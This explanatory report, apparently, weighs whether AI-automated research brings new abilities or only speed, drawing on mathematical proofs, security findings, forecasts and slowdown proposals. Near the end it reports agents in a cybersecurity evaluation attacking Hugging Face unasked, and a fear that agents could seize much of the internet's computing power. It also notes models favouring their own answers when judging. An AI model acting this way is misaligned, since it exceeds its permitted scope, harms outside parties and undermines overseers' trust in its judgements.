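Negative results about AI also go out of date quickly. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, repeated the tests behind 50 widely cited findings about language models. By September 2026, 44% of the effects had largely disappeared in newer models and another 34% had weakened. Most that disappeared were failures of ability, such as miscounting letters or inventing citations. The effects that lasted mostly concerned preferences and judgement, and models' tendency to favour their own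 answers when judging had grown stronger. That bias could be a serious problem for a laboratory that relied on agents to decide which of their own research directions to continue.

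## What do AI discoveries in mathematics and computer security show?

AI has made many more documented discoveries in mathematics and computer security than in tests of AI research. A computer can check a proof, and programmers can confirm a security flaw by reproducing it, so outsiders can tell when AI has found something people had missed.

### Discovery rates up to August 2026

In August 2026, METR gathered public records of discoveries in several fields to see whether the pace had changed around the start of the year. The clearest change was in software vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker could exploit. The developers of OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, disclosed 6 in all of 2025 and 39 by early August 2026. AI found at least 18 of the 39. For cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, the number rose from 9 in 2025 to 36 by late June 2026.

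Serious flaws increased more slowly. Of the 15 cURL flaws that METR could link to AI, 12 were low severity. Across all software, disclosures grew 45% in the first half of 2026 compared with the previous six months, but the number of flaws that attackers were known to be using grew only 10%. That number may catch up, because attackers can take months or years to use a flaw.

Most of these flaws are probably new examples of familiar mistakes, so they show that AI can search code faster than people can, but are weak evidence that it can come up with new ideas. Weaknesses in cryptography itself are harder to find. Anthropic spent $100,000 on having Claude Mythos Preview look for them, with instructions to ignore "low hanging fruit", and the model found some weaknesses (Willison, 2026).

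METR thought mathematics had probably sped up too, but had trouble measuring by how much. More solutions to the problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős left open were appearing, but there was no reliable earlier rate to compare them with. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), the status of 111 problems on the main list changed from open to solved between January 2024 and August 2025, but some of those had been solved years before. AI had also helped settle three problems on older lists of famous problems in 2026. One was the Jacobian conjecture, which Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, disproved with Claude for three or more dimensions. The change was recent. Brand (2026), in *Where is the acceleration of science?*, found that papers up to 2025 had no more theorems than before and no fewer errors in their proofs.

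METR saw no clear acceleration in any of seven records of optimisation, including the strength of the chess program Stockfish and the time needed to train NanoGPT. AI made five contributions to the NanoGPT record, but they were a small part of the total gain. METR found this puzzling because in January a research team had beaten the best known results on all five optimisation problems it tried, while spending very little.

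The optimisation records are the closest of the three to AI development, so the lack of acceleration there is evidence against a rapid loop. But METR warned that AI companies may be finding better algorithms and keeping them secret. Some companies also limit how much their public models help with building AI. In security, people may simply have spent more on looking for vulnerabilities.

### What changed in the autumn

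One of METR's seven flat records improved within three months. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices by the method taught in schools takes about n³ operations, and mathematicians have been trying to lower the exponent since the 1960s. It fell from 2.8074 in 1969 to 2.3755 in 1990, but six improvements after 2010 lowered it by a total of only 0.0024. In October 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated method that lowers it to 9/4, or 2.25, a reduction about 50 times as large as the previous six combined. In November, OpenAI published a proof that no method can do better.

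Many researchers had expected the exponent to be 2. The result showed that this value, which they had been aiming for, was impossible, so it did more than speed up work that people were confident would succeed.

Training a neural network consists largely of matrix multiplication, but this discovery will probably not make training faster, because methods of this kind usually save time only on matrices far larger than anyone uses. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson knew of no direct practical use for any of the results OpenAI had released earlier that month, though he expected some to have practical value once people understood the ideas (Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*).

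That earlier release, on 6 October, contained 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 open problems, and the model solved or made progress on 372 of them. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that it fully solved 63% of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27%. For 42%, OpenAI also supplied a complete proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI soon withdrew three proofs, and 14 others needed repairs, which is normal for new mathematics.

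Later in October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The proof also settles the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. That conjecture is about how little room it takes to turn a needle, and human mathematicians had settled its three-dimensional case only in 2025.

The most famous result came on 20 November, when Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that all the important zeros of a certain function lie on one line. The further the zeros can be from that line, the less precisely mathematicians can predict how many prime numbers there are below a given size. Before 2026, nobody could rule out zeros almost half a unit from the line. AI had reduced this limit to 3/8 before Alpöge's announcement (Aaronson 2026, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved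 the Riemann Hypothesis*).

The full hypothesis is much stronger than that partial result. There are about 1.8 × 10^22 primes below 10^24. The standard estimate of that number could be wrong by roughly 10^21 if zeros could lie 3/8 from the line, but the error is only about 10^12 if they all lie on it. The mathematician Tim Santens wrote in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) that even the partial result, known as quasi-Riemann, had seemed to him like "complete science fiction".

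Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, probably more than people had ever written in the language (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo checked all of it within a day using two independent programs, and neither found an error (Rubinstein, 2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). Within a week, Anthropic had used Claude to shorten the proof to 76,000 lines (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI #196*).

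AI companies may pick the famous problems that happen to suit AI. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) avoided some of this bias by ranking open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most discussed, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The most resolved in any earlier year was four.

### New ideas or new combinations

Experts can already trace some of the ideas in these proofs to earlier work. Roman Sauer, another of the mathematicians who wrote to Proofs and Prompts, found one of his own tricks in two of OpenAI's October solutions. The trick replaces a manifold, a space that looks flat from close up, with an object from ergodic theory, which studies how systems behave in the long run. OpenAI's model used the trick, along with two papers that build on it, to solve two problems that Sauer thought "could not be farther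 apart". Although the central trick was known, Sauer called the solutions "deeply creative".

By Alpöge's account, the Riemann proof also develops an older argument, which Sergei Stepanov used to prove an easier version of the hypothesis with polynomials in place of whole numbers. Stepanov's method finds an upper limit on how many solutions an equation can have. Suppose there are N solutions, and we can build a polynomial of degree D that has a zero repeated m times at each one. A polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros, counting repeats, so N × m can't exceed D, and N is at most D/m. With a degree of 1,000 and zeros repeated 10 times, there are at most 100 solutions. More repeats give a tighter limit if the degree doesn't grow as fast.

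Mathematicians usually find a polynomial's repeated zeros by differentiating it, but nobody knew how to do anything similar with whole numbers. The new proof gets a similar effect from theta lifts, an established way of turning one highly symmetric function into another. It links many lifts in a chain, with each lift acting as another repeat. Alpöge had worked out a simpler case with Claude and found the right setting for the general one. Claude then proposed a chain of about √X lifts for a sum over primes and their powers up to X, or about a thousand when X is a million. Alpöge thought this line alone would astonish other mathematicians.

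The neuroscientist Tony Zador considers the proof closer to brute force. He writes in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that, as far as anyone can yet tell, the proof needed no new kind of mathematics. He compares Claude's approach to that of Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 by searching much further ahead than a person could. In March 2026, the mathematician Terence Tao had said that a problem like this would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a connection between areas that nobody had connected. If Alpöge's description is right, the proof seems to have made such a connection.

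Alpöge goes further and calls one of the ideas in the simpler case "new and shocking". Aaronson sees "clever new ideas" in OpenAI's October papers. These judgements could change, because no one has yet written out the whole Riemann proof in ordinary mathematical language. Rubinstein and several AI models have produced a 265-page guide to the proof, but the guide still assumes 13 statements without proving them.

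The evidence so far mostly shows AI connecting known methods in surprising ways, with some new technical ideas. This may be enough to find a new architecture, if Patel is right that doing so takes less originality than people assume, but it may not be enough to start a new branch of mathematics.

Nobody has pointed to an AI system that has done so. Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees "very little evidence" that current systems can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields. People chose almost all the problems that AI has solved. Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, expects people to keep deciding which mathematics matters. Charlie O'Neill sees a similar limit in AI research. According to 张, in *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, O'Neill told Patel in September that human intuition, not optimisation, led Alec Radford to bet on predicting text while DeepMind was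 trying to reach intelligence through games.

Patel concedes that AI has made most of its progress in the parts of mathematics that are easiest to check, such as finding counterexamples. But djbinder found that counterexamples made up about a fifth of AI's results on the 300 most discussed problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Leech and colleagues put them at 21% of OpenAI's October results. A counterexample needs only one case that breaks a rule, whereas most of these proofs had to cover every case.

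### How much earlier the results came

Whether the proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows more than a speedup depends partly on how long people are given to reach the same result. According to Zador, Tao said in October that the problem was still beyond AI, and that people and AI together might make further progress around 2050. The proof came five weeks later. If people are given 20 years, Tao's estimate would put the proof outside the limit, but if they are given 50, it may only have come early. Forecasters expected a proof sooner than Tao did, but a week before the announcement they still put it at 2035, according to a post by Yudkowsky that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*.

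A theorem that people would never have proved would show that an AI system can go beyond human knowledge, but not that building the system required automated development. It would therefore leave open whether recursive self-improvement expands what AI can do. People were still directing the research at OpenAI and Anthropic when the companies built these models, so human-led development with a lot of help from AI may have been enough.

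### Will AI research go the same way?

Patel thinks the same thing will happen to AI research. In 2023, models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 they won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in September 2026 one solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a million-dollar prize problem about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. Patel replies to Ord that AI did this without being able to ask powerful questions, and that AI companies need such questions even less than mathematicians do. Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within a couple of months.

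Yudkowsky draws a similar conclusion from the Riemann proof, arguing that the methods behind it should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including making AI better. He also points out that, over three decades, people had named proving the Riemann hypothesis in advance as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. That makes the proof stronger evidence than a solution to a problem that someone called important only after AI had solved it.

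However, a proof is unusually easy to check. Once Lean has verified it, the proof holds for every number it covers, however large, whereas a small test of a training method doesn't guarantee that the method will work at a larger scale. People still have to confirm that the statement in Lean matches the original problem, as Rubinstein did for the Riemann proof, but only once.

The cost of failed attempts also matters. OpenAI's model made progress on about one problem in eleven, and Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the cost at $100 to $1,000 per result. If failures cost as much as successes, all 4,000 attempts cost between $400,000 and $4 million. If a convincing test of a new architecture cost $1 million, 4,000 tests would cost $4 billion, and a laboratory would need to be much better at choosing which ideas to test.

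In reply to critics, Patel argues that developers already have a good measure for pretraining: how well a model predicts text it has not seen. But as with his video-game test, developers have to train a new architecture before they can measure it. His argument is stronger for work on training data, the larger source of progress in his pretraining experiment. Most of the gains in public datasets came from better filtering and artificial data, and machine-learning researchers can work on both without expertise in another field.

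Patel also accepts that AI is still narrow. He says that GPT-6 can solve famous mathematics problems but can't replace his video editor, although it does almost everything better than GPT-3 did. He expects automated research to make as much progress in one year as there was between those two models, and thinks the result would be AI that is general in the way people are. The first prediction is about speed, but the second is right only if that much more progress would produce the kind of learning GPT-6 still lacks, and success in mathematics doesn't show that it would. Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, instead expects AI to make experiments far easier to run without making models dramatically different in nature.

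Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, explained his slower forecast in a debate that Patel hosted on 27 November. He doesn't think the evidence justifies much confidence in a software intelligence explosion, in which perhaps ten years of progress would happen in six months without more chips or real-world data. He gives it a 10–20% chance over the next three years. Mathematics adds little evidence about this, because proving a theorem doesn't require new real-world data or large training experiments.

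His opponent, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, put the chance above 50%. He thinks companies are slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027, and that faster research will then soon overcome current weaknesses such as the need for huge amounts of data. He expects the resulting AI to learn quickly from all kinds of experience, which would be a new class of ability if abilities are classed by how a system learns. We can't judge from the Riemann proof whether he is right, because Claude could draw on a great deal of existing mathematics and did not have to learn lastingly from a few examples.

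## Could faster development cycles reorganise society without any new capability?

Some people who expect AI to transform society think a sufficiently large gain in speed would be enough, whether or not recursive self-improvement leads to new kinds of ability.

### What the argument assumes

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei predicted that AI would compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years, which he called the "compressed 21st century". He thinks a small number of discoveries drive more than half of all progress in biology, and that many more talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. Scientists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Amodei takes such delays as evidence that a shortage of insight, as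 well as of experiments, often slows biology.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI will probably drive a century of technological progress in less than ten years. They estimate that the world's research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while AI's total cognitive work is growing more than 500 times as fast as humans'. Once AI does about as much of this work as humans do, total research effort would start to grow far faster than it ever has.

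Both predictions assume AI that is much more capable than the models of 2026. Amodei's 5 to 10 years begin only when AI is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and can work alone for weeks. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume AI that can meaningfully replace human researchers. People who hold the speed-only view can accept both predictions, because they think human-led development would eventually have produced such systems too. But these systems may need abilities that current models lack, such as good research taste, so the arguments don't show that AI could transform society with the abilities it already has.

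Anthropic predicts major changes even if AI capabilities stay frozen. It writes that a company of 100 people can increasingly do the work of one with 1,000, because each employee directs many AI agents. If this is right, society could change a great deal without new capabilities or faster development cycles, since the change would come from people using existing models.

### What a faster pace changes by itself

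MacAskill and Moorhouse ask readers to imagine the discoveries and events of 1925 to 2025 compressed into the decade after 1925. In this timeline, the Manhattan Project starts in October 1926, and the first atomic bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, wrote that if they had needed to decide within 24 hours, their course would probably have been "filled with far more risks".

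The weapons in this example are no more powerful than the real ones, and the danger comes from people having to make the same decisions in a tenth of the time. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that speeding up only technology has the same effect as slowing down everything else. They compare it to a century of normal technological change in which people are awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

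A much smaller acceleration would cause similar problems. Suppose a government takes four years to turn a concern about AI into a rule. If AI development becomes twice as fast, AI will advance as much in those four years as it used to in eight, and the government would have to finish in two years to keep up as well as before.

Public models have reached a time horizon of 27 hours on METR's measure. If that doubled every seven months, as horizons once did, it would reach about a year and a half of full-time work after four years. If it doubled every 3.6 months, it would reach about 140 years of full-time work. Neither trend is likely to continue unchanged for that long, but people writing a rule today would have to plan for very different systems in the two cases.

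A lead over competitors would also be worth more. If progress doubles in speed, a company that is three months ahead has a lead that used to take six months to build. By dprkay's figures for Anthropic's internal capability index, a three-month lead has grown from about 4 points to about 7. Rivals can still catch up in three months, so the larger gap matters only if the leader can use it quickly. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

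Cunningham and colleagues also expect speed to hurt workers. They compare the effect to the China Shock, the surge of Chinese imports that put many American manufacturing workers out of work. Some economists think it did so much harm partly because it happened so fast. Suppose AI reduces the number of people an occupation needs by 30%, and 3% of the original workforce retires each year. If the change takes ten years, employers could make the whole reduction by not replacing people who retire. If it takes five, retirements cover only half of it, and another 15% of the original workforce has to leave earlier than planned.

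Cunningham and colleagues also worry that courts, regulators and democratic procedures would lag behind, and that political leaders could use a temporary gain in power to take control of institutions. None of these problems requires a new kind of AI, but the effect on workers requires employers to adopt AI faster, not just laboratories to develop it faster.

### What forecasters expected

In a small pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR asked 18 people whether AI progress would triple in speed before 2029 (*Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, August 2025). Eight had experience in machine learning or in forecasting AI, and 10 were "superforecasters", people with excellent records in general forecasting.

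A tripling required effective compute to grow by as large a factor in some two-year period as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. For example, if it grew ninefold a year in those six years, it would have to grow 729-fold a year for two years. This is a much larger change than the doubling METR later found at Anthropic. The median expert gave a tripling a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster gave it 8%.

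The two groups' forecasts moved closer together when METR asked them to suppose that AI could outperform human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects. The experts' median barely changed, at 20.5%, while the superforecasters' rose to 18%. Better-than-human scores on day-long research tasks would have been much less informative, since many participants already expected such scores by 2027.

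The experts and superforecasters disagreed far more about what would follow. METR asked about four extreme events, including global energy consumption doubling or halving within a year and disasters on the scale of COVID-19. The experts' median estimate was above 18% for every event, while the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Both groups raised their estimates by similar proportions when METR asked them to assume a threefold or tenfold acceleration, so the gap remained.

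In their explanations, the study's experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AI had reached artificial general intelligence, and they predicted huge changes in energy consumption for that reason. Their prediction therefore depended on new abilities, not on speed alone. The superforecasters disagreed about whether the acceleration would imply general intelligence. They doubted that even general intelligence would change energy consumption that much, because of physical and technical barriers and human intervention.

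METR treats the results as only suggestive because there were so few participants. Only five of the eight experts had a relevant advanced degree or research experience in machine learning, and some individual answers differed by several orders of magnitude. The forecasts also predate the acceleration METR measured in 2026.

### The slow path from laboratory to society

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, not when laboratories develop it. A long chain of causes separates the two, which gives companies, institutions and governments many chances to shape the outcome. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore worry less about how fast AI develops than about how people use it. They think this would remain true even if AI began to improve itself.

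Narayanan's slides on *AI as Normal Technology* divide the path from research to widespread use into stages. Researchers invent a method, such as the language model. Companies then turn it into products, such as a code editor with AI built in. People start using the products for simple things, and only later adapt how they work to take full advantage of them. Automated AI research would directly speed up the first stage, and AI that writes software might speed up the second. But people would still need time to change their habits and reorganise their work.

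*Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* adds court cases, legal compliance, old computer systems and political opposition to the list of obstacles. Its author thinks people are too quick to assume that competition will overcome them. Opposition can also slow the laboratories. Cunningham and colleagues report that at least 20 American data centre projects were cancelled because of local resistance in the first three months of 2026.

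Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by Yotzov and others in which nine in ten of more than 5,000 executives said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8% over the next three. That productivity gain is less than half a per cent a year, and doubling it would still not transform a company.

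This is strong evidence that capability can rise very quickly without changing most workplaces. It is weaker evidence about the next few years, because models were much less capable for most of those three years, and coding agents became widely useful only towards the end. Executives may also miss small gains by individual employees. But the survey makes it unlikely that companies of 100 people are already commonly doing the work of 1,000.

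Drug development shows how Amdahl's law limits the benefits of faster research. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that a drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to get through the regulatory process in the United States or Europe. Suppose a new drug needs four years of laboratory work followed by eight years of trials and review. If AI makes the laboratory work ten times faster, the total falls from 12 years to 8.4, so the drug arrives only 1.4 times as fast. Even if the laboratory work took no time, the drug would arrive only 1.5 times as fast.

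A treatment discovered in the first year of Amodei's compressed century might therefore not reach patients until the eighth or ninth. Amodei's own list of limits on what intelligence can achieve includes the speed of experiments on living things, missing data, the unpredictability of complex systems, and laws and habits that people are slow to change. He expects AI to find ways around many of these limits over time. For example, regulators could accept computer simulations in place of some animal tests, and drugs with larger effects need smaller trials. If such changes cut the eight years to four, the same drug would take 4.4 years in total and arrive 2.7 times as fast. In this example, shortening the regulatory process saves more time than any further improvement in laboratory research could.

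### If adoption sets the pace

Amdahl's law limits how soon a particular drug arrives, but it doesn't limit how many drugs arrive. If laboratories produced ten times as many good candidates every year, ten times as many new drugs could reach patients each year after an eight-year delay. But regulators and hospitals would have to handle all of them, and Amodei warns that without reform AI will "simply jam or overload this system".

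Faster cycles can affect even organisations that adopt new technology at a fixed pace. Suppose a hospital replaces its software every five years. If AI development doubles in speed, each replacement brings ten years of progress at the old pace instead of five, even though the hospital skips the versions in between. The hospital would fail to benefit only if its staff could not use the better software, for example because their procedures or the law stayed the same.

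Slow institutions can also make fast progress more dangerous. Critics of the "speed is enough" argument point out that AI cannot hurry elections, but this means that if AI develops twice as fast, a government elected for four years has to deal with eight years' worth of progress before voters can replace it. MacAskill and Moorhouse give a small example from the COVID-19 pandemic. American regulators met to consider the Pfizer vaccine almost a month after its trial results came out, possibly in part because the law requires them to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. Delays like this can hold up a government's response to a new threat as well as the benefits of a new technology.

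The slow-adoption objection is therefore strongest against predictions of rapid economic growth or quick cures. It is weaker against the worry that institutions will fall behind, unless slow adoption also delays harmful uses of AI.

### Where adoption is already fast

Programmers have adopted AI very quickly. Developers recorded about one billion code changes in 2025 on GitHub, the platform that hosts most of the world's software. By mid-2026 they were recording 275 million a week, a rate of about 14 billion a year, and GitHub was struggling to keep up. As with the lines of code at Anthropic, this count exaggerates the gain in useful work, but it does show how fast people can change their behaviour when they can install a tool in minutes, test the results with little effort and start without anyone's permission.

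Even so, the slow steps soon become a problem. Anthropic found that once Claude was writing much more code, its employees could not review it fast enough. Staff also came up with far more ideas and projects than the company could pursue.

Computer security is the best example of a field where faster development cycles could cause harm without any new kind of ability. In Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious flaws in a few weeks. People already knew how to find such flaws, but not that many so quickly. Maintainers then had to write and test a fix for each one and get users to install it.

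Suppose defenders can fix 250 of these flaws a week, so fixing all ten thousand takes 40 weeks. If attackers get an equally good model after six months, 3,500 flaws are still open. If AI development doubles in speed and attackers get the model after three months, 6,750 are open. The flaws and the model are the same in both cases, but the faster pace almost doubles the number of flaws that attackers could use. Defenders could reduce the damage by fixing the worst flaws first, and AI can help them write fixes. Actual damage seems limited so far, since METR found only a small rise in flaws that attackers were known to be using.

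Attackers don't need regulators to approve their use of AI or companies to reorganise around it, so harmful uses might spread faster than beneficial ones. A general figure for how slowly businesses adopt AI could therefore be a misleading guide to how quickly harmful uses spread. *AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that the effects of AI may be gradual at first, but disputes that this makes AI like earlier technologies. It also warns against slowing down defences while adversaries improve their attacks.

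AI can also cause harm before its developer releases it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to. This counts against the view that risks arise only at deployment. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that giving agents access to outside systems is a form of deployment, and that OpenAI could have controlled it. But if laboratories are among the fastest adopters of their own models, slow adoption elsewhere gives little protection against accidents inside laboratories.

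### Calls to slow down

In September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slowing the improvement of AI. One was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to help build the next generation. The other was the Hugging Face attack. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a similar but more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet's computing power and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

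Amodei wrote that slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers of later ones. By 2026, he thought, researchers could learn a great deal from current models, so an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk. On this view, speed is itself a danger. After a delay, the same models would still arrive, but developers would understand them better and the public would have had more time to decide how to use them.

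Amodei's plan begins with giving outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees, which Anthropic committed to at once. It then calls for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and for governments to seek an agreement with authoritarian states. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation with a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Amodei still considered a complete halt impossible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

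Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days after developing a significantly more capable model before using it to improve later models. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic will voluntarily try a 14-day wait. The company has also delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (how reliably the model behaves as its developers intend).

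In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project estimates how long these measures would delay AI progress. The organisation's model suggests that a 60-to-90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about 2 months, and AI that can do nearly all office work by about 3.5 to 5 months. With a 14-day wait, the delays would be about 2 and 4 weeks, respectively. All these estimates are very uncertain.

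According to the same model, the six-week pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. Amodei calls the delay "very substantial", but he is comparing it with Anthropic's lead over its competitors, which may be only a few months, so a delay can use up much of one company's lead while hardly slowing AI as a whole.

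Lifland thinks making superintelligent AI safe would take many years, and wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible, followed by an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown. The proposed waiting period would be useful for testing a new model or fixing the worst security flaws, but a few extra months would be far too little for a government that takes four years to make a rule.

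## What evidence would tell the two apart?

Most of the published evidence that AI development is speeding up would look the same whether or not automated research leads to new kinds of ability. Scores on capability indices should rise faster in either case. Engineers with good coding agents write more code whether they are refining the Transformer or replacing it. Companies can also shorten the time between releases by making each update smaller.

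A useful test needs a result that is much more likely under one view than the other. Suppose someone considers the speed-only and expansion views equally likely, and thinks the index had a 90% chance of doubling its pace under the speed-only view and a 95% chance under the expansion view. After seeing the doubling, they should raise their probability for the expansion view from 50% to only 0.95/(0.90 + 0.95), or about 51%.

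| Observation | Speed-only view | Expansion view | Speed is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pace of a capability index | Faster | Faster | Faster |
| Capability at fixed training compute | Levels off as existing architectures run out of gains | Keeps rising, or rises again after a new design | Either |
| Capability gained from ten times the compute | About the same as before | More than before | Either |
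| Gains that AI proposes | Mostly tuning and better data | Some large gains from new designs or ways of learning | Either |
| Model trained only on text from before a breakthrough | Misses it, or needs strong hints | Finds it | Either |
| Tasks that no system can do yet | Fall sooner, but at the index scores people forecast | Some fall at much lower scores, or fall when people would have missed the deadline | Society changes even if none fall |
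| AI progress during the time it takes to make a rule | No prediction | No prediction | Grows, and causes harm |

For these predictions to be testable, both sides need to agree on a deadline for human researchers before they see the results.

### Holding training compute fixed

Once a year, a company could train a model with its newest methods and the same amount of training compute as in the first year. Any rise in scores would come from better methods. If automated research is running out of ways to improve existing architectures, the yearly gains should shrink.

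The test takes a smaller share of a company's training compute over time. If the compute used to train its flagship models grows fourfold a year, repeating a run the size of the first flagship's takes a sixteenth of the current flagship's compute after two years and about a thousandth after five.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) suggests tracking a similar measure, the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. But a company can calculate this only for levels that models have already reached, so the measure can't reveal a new ability. Measuring the performance reached with a fixed amount of compute avoids this problem.

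A levelling curve could still be misleading if the newest methods work only in large training runs. The company could check by training models with its old and new methods at one, ten and a hundred times the fixed budget. Suppose the old methods score 100, 115 and 130 at those sizes, and the new ones score 108, 129 and 150. The new methods would gain only 8 points in the smallest run, but each tenfold increase in compute would add 21 points instead of 15, which would meet the slope test for a new capability class.

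Extra compute can also go uncounted. A small model might be trained on text that a much larger model generated, or it might score higher because it runs for longer before answering. The company would have to count the compute used to produce the training data and keep the running time per answer fixed.

Settings that suit one length of training run may fail at another. In *Auto-Research Arena* (2026), programs that agents found using short training runs kept their advantage when trained four to five times as long. Beyond that, some were held back because the agents had set their learning rates to fall almost to zero by then.

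A curve that levels off would be stronger evidence against expansion than a curve that keeps rising would be for it. A continued rise might only mean that the Transformer has more room for improvement than sceptics expect.

### How long the difference would take to show

Suppose two companies have the same published index, which used to rise 8 points a year and now rises 16, but different scores at fixed compute.

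| | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published index, both companies | 100 | 116 | 132 | 148 | 164 | 180 |
| Fixed-compute score, company A | 100 | 109 | 116 | 121 | 124 | 126 |
| Fixed-compute score, company B | 100 | 109 | 118 | 127 | 136 | 145 |

Company A's methods yield shrinking gains, and it keeps up by buying more chips. Larger training runs account for 54 points of its 80-point rise. If ten times the compute adds 15 points, A needs about 4,000 times its original training compute by the fifth year, a 5.2-fold increase each year. Company B needs only about 215 times its original compute. A's growth is plausible, since Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010.

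Suppose each fixed-compute score could be off by 3 points in either direction. After two years, A has gained 9 points in the first year and 7 in the second, and a difference of 2 could easily be chance. After four years, it has gained 16 points in the first half and 8 in the second. That comparison uses three scores and counts the middle one twice, so its margin of error is 3 × √(1 + 4 + 1), or about 7 points, and the difference of 8 is just large enough to detect.

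If the company halved the error by training several copies and using more tests, three years would be enough. A's gain would have fallen from 9 points in the first year to 5 in the third, a drop of 4 points with a margin of error of 3.

Three or four years is a long time to wait when some forecasters expect companies to fully automate AI research in 2027. But a company that has kept its old recipes and datasets could now train models with its methods from 2024, 2025 and 2026, using the same compute for each, and see whether the gains have begun to shrink. Published figures for training compute would also help outsiders, because A's would grow much faster than B's.

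### Recording every gain

Cunningham and colleagues want to know which kinds of algorithm AI-assisted research improves most, and what share of technical advances AI produces. A company could find out by recording each improvement as it happens. The record would need to include what changed, who proposed it, how much compute it saved at two or more scales, and how much the test cost. Keeping the record would take little more than staff time.

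The record should weight gains by size. Suppose agents find 40 adjustments that each make training 2% more efficient, and a person proposes one new design that makes it three times as efficient. Together, the adjustments make training about 2.2 times as efficient. The agents have made 98% of the discoveries but only 42% of the progress, measured on a logarithmic scale.

Deciding who proposed an idea will often be hard. A researcher might ask an agent for ways to save memory, get twenty suggestions, and combine two of them. Reviewers could at least classify each gain as tuning, data, a new component or a new way of learning before they find out where it came from.

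The company should also record ideas that failed and ideas that nobody tested. If managers give agents compute only for small changes, a record of successes will contain only small changes, whatever the agents are capable of.

### Looking for a breakthrough that people already made

According to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*, Google DeepMind chief executive Demis Hassabis has proposed testing whether an AI system trained only on knowledge available up to 1911 could derive general relativity independently, as Einstein did in 1915.

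A natural version for AI research would train a system only on text from before the Transformer's publication in 2017. Researchers would then give it the translation tests and chips of the time and see what it designed. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment, but several groups have trained models with much earlier cutoffs.

One of the largest is talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model that Levine, Duvenaud and Radford trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931 (*Introducing talkie*, 2026). They suggest testing such models on later inventions, such as the helicopter and Alan Turing's theoretical computer. So far they have tested whether models with no knowledge of digital computers can learn to program in Python from a few examples. The models' correct programs were all either one line long or small changes to an example. In the best case, a model turned a cipher's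 encoding program into a decoding program by changing a plus sign to a minus sign.

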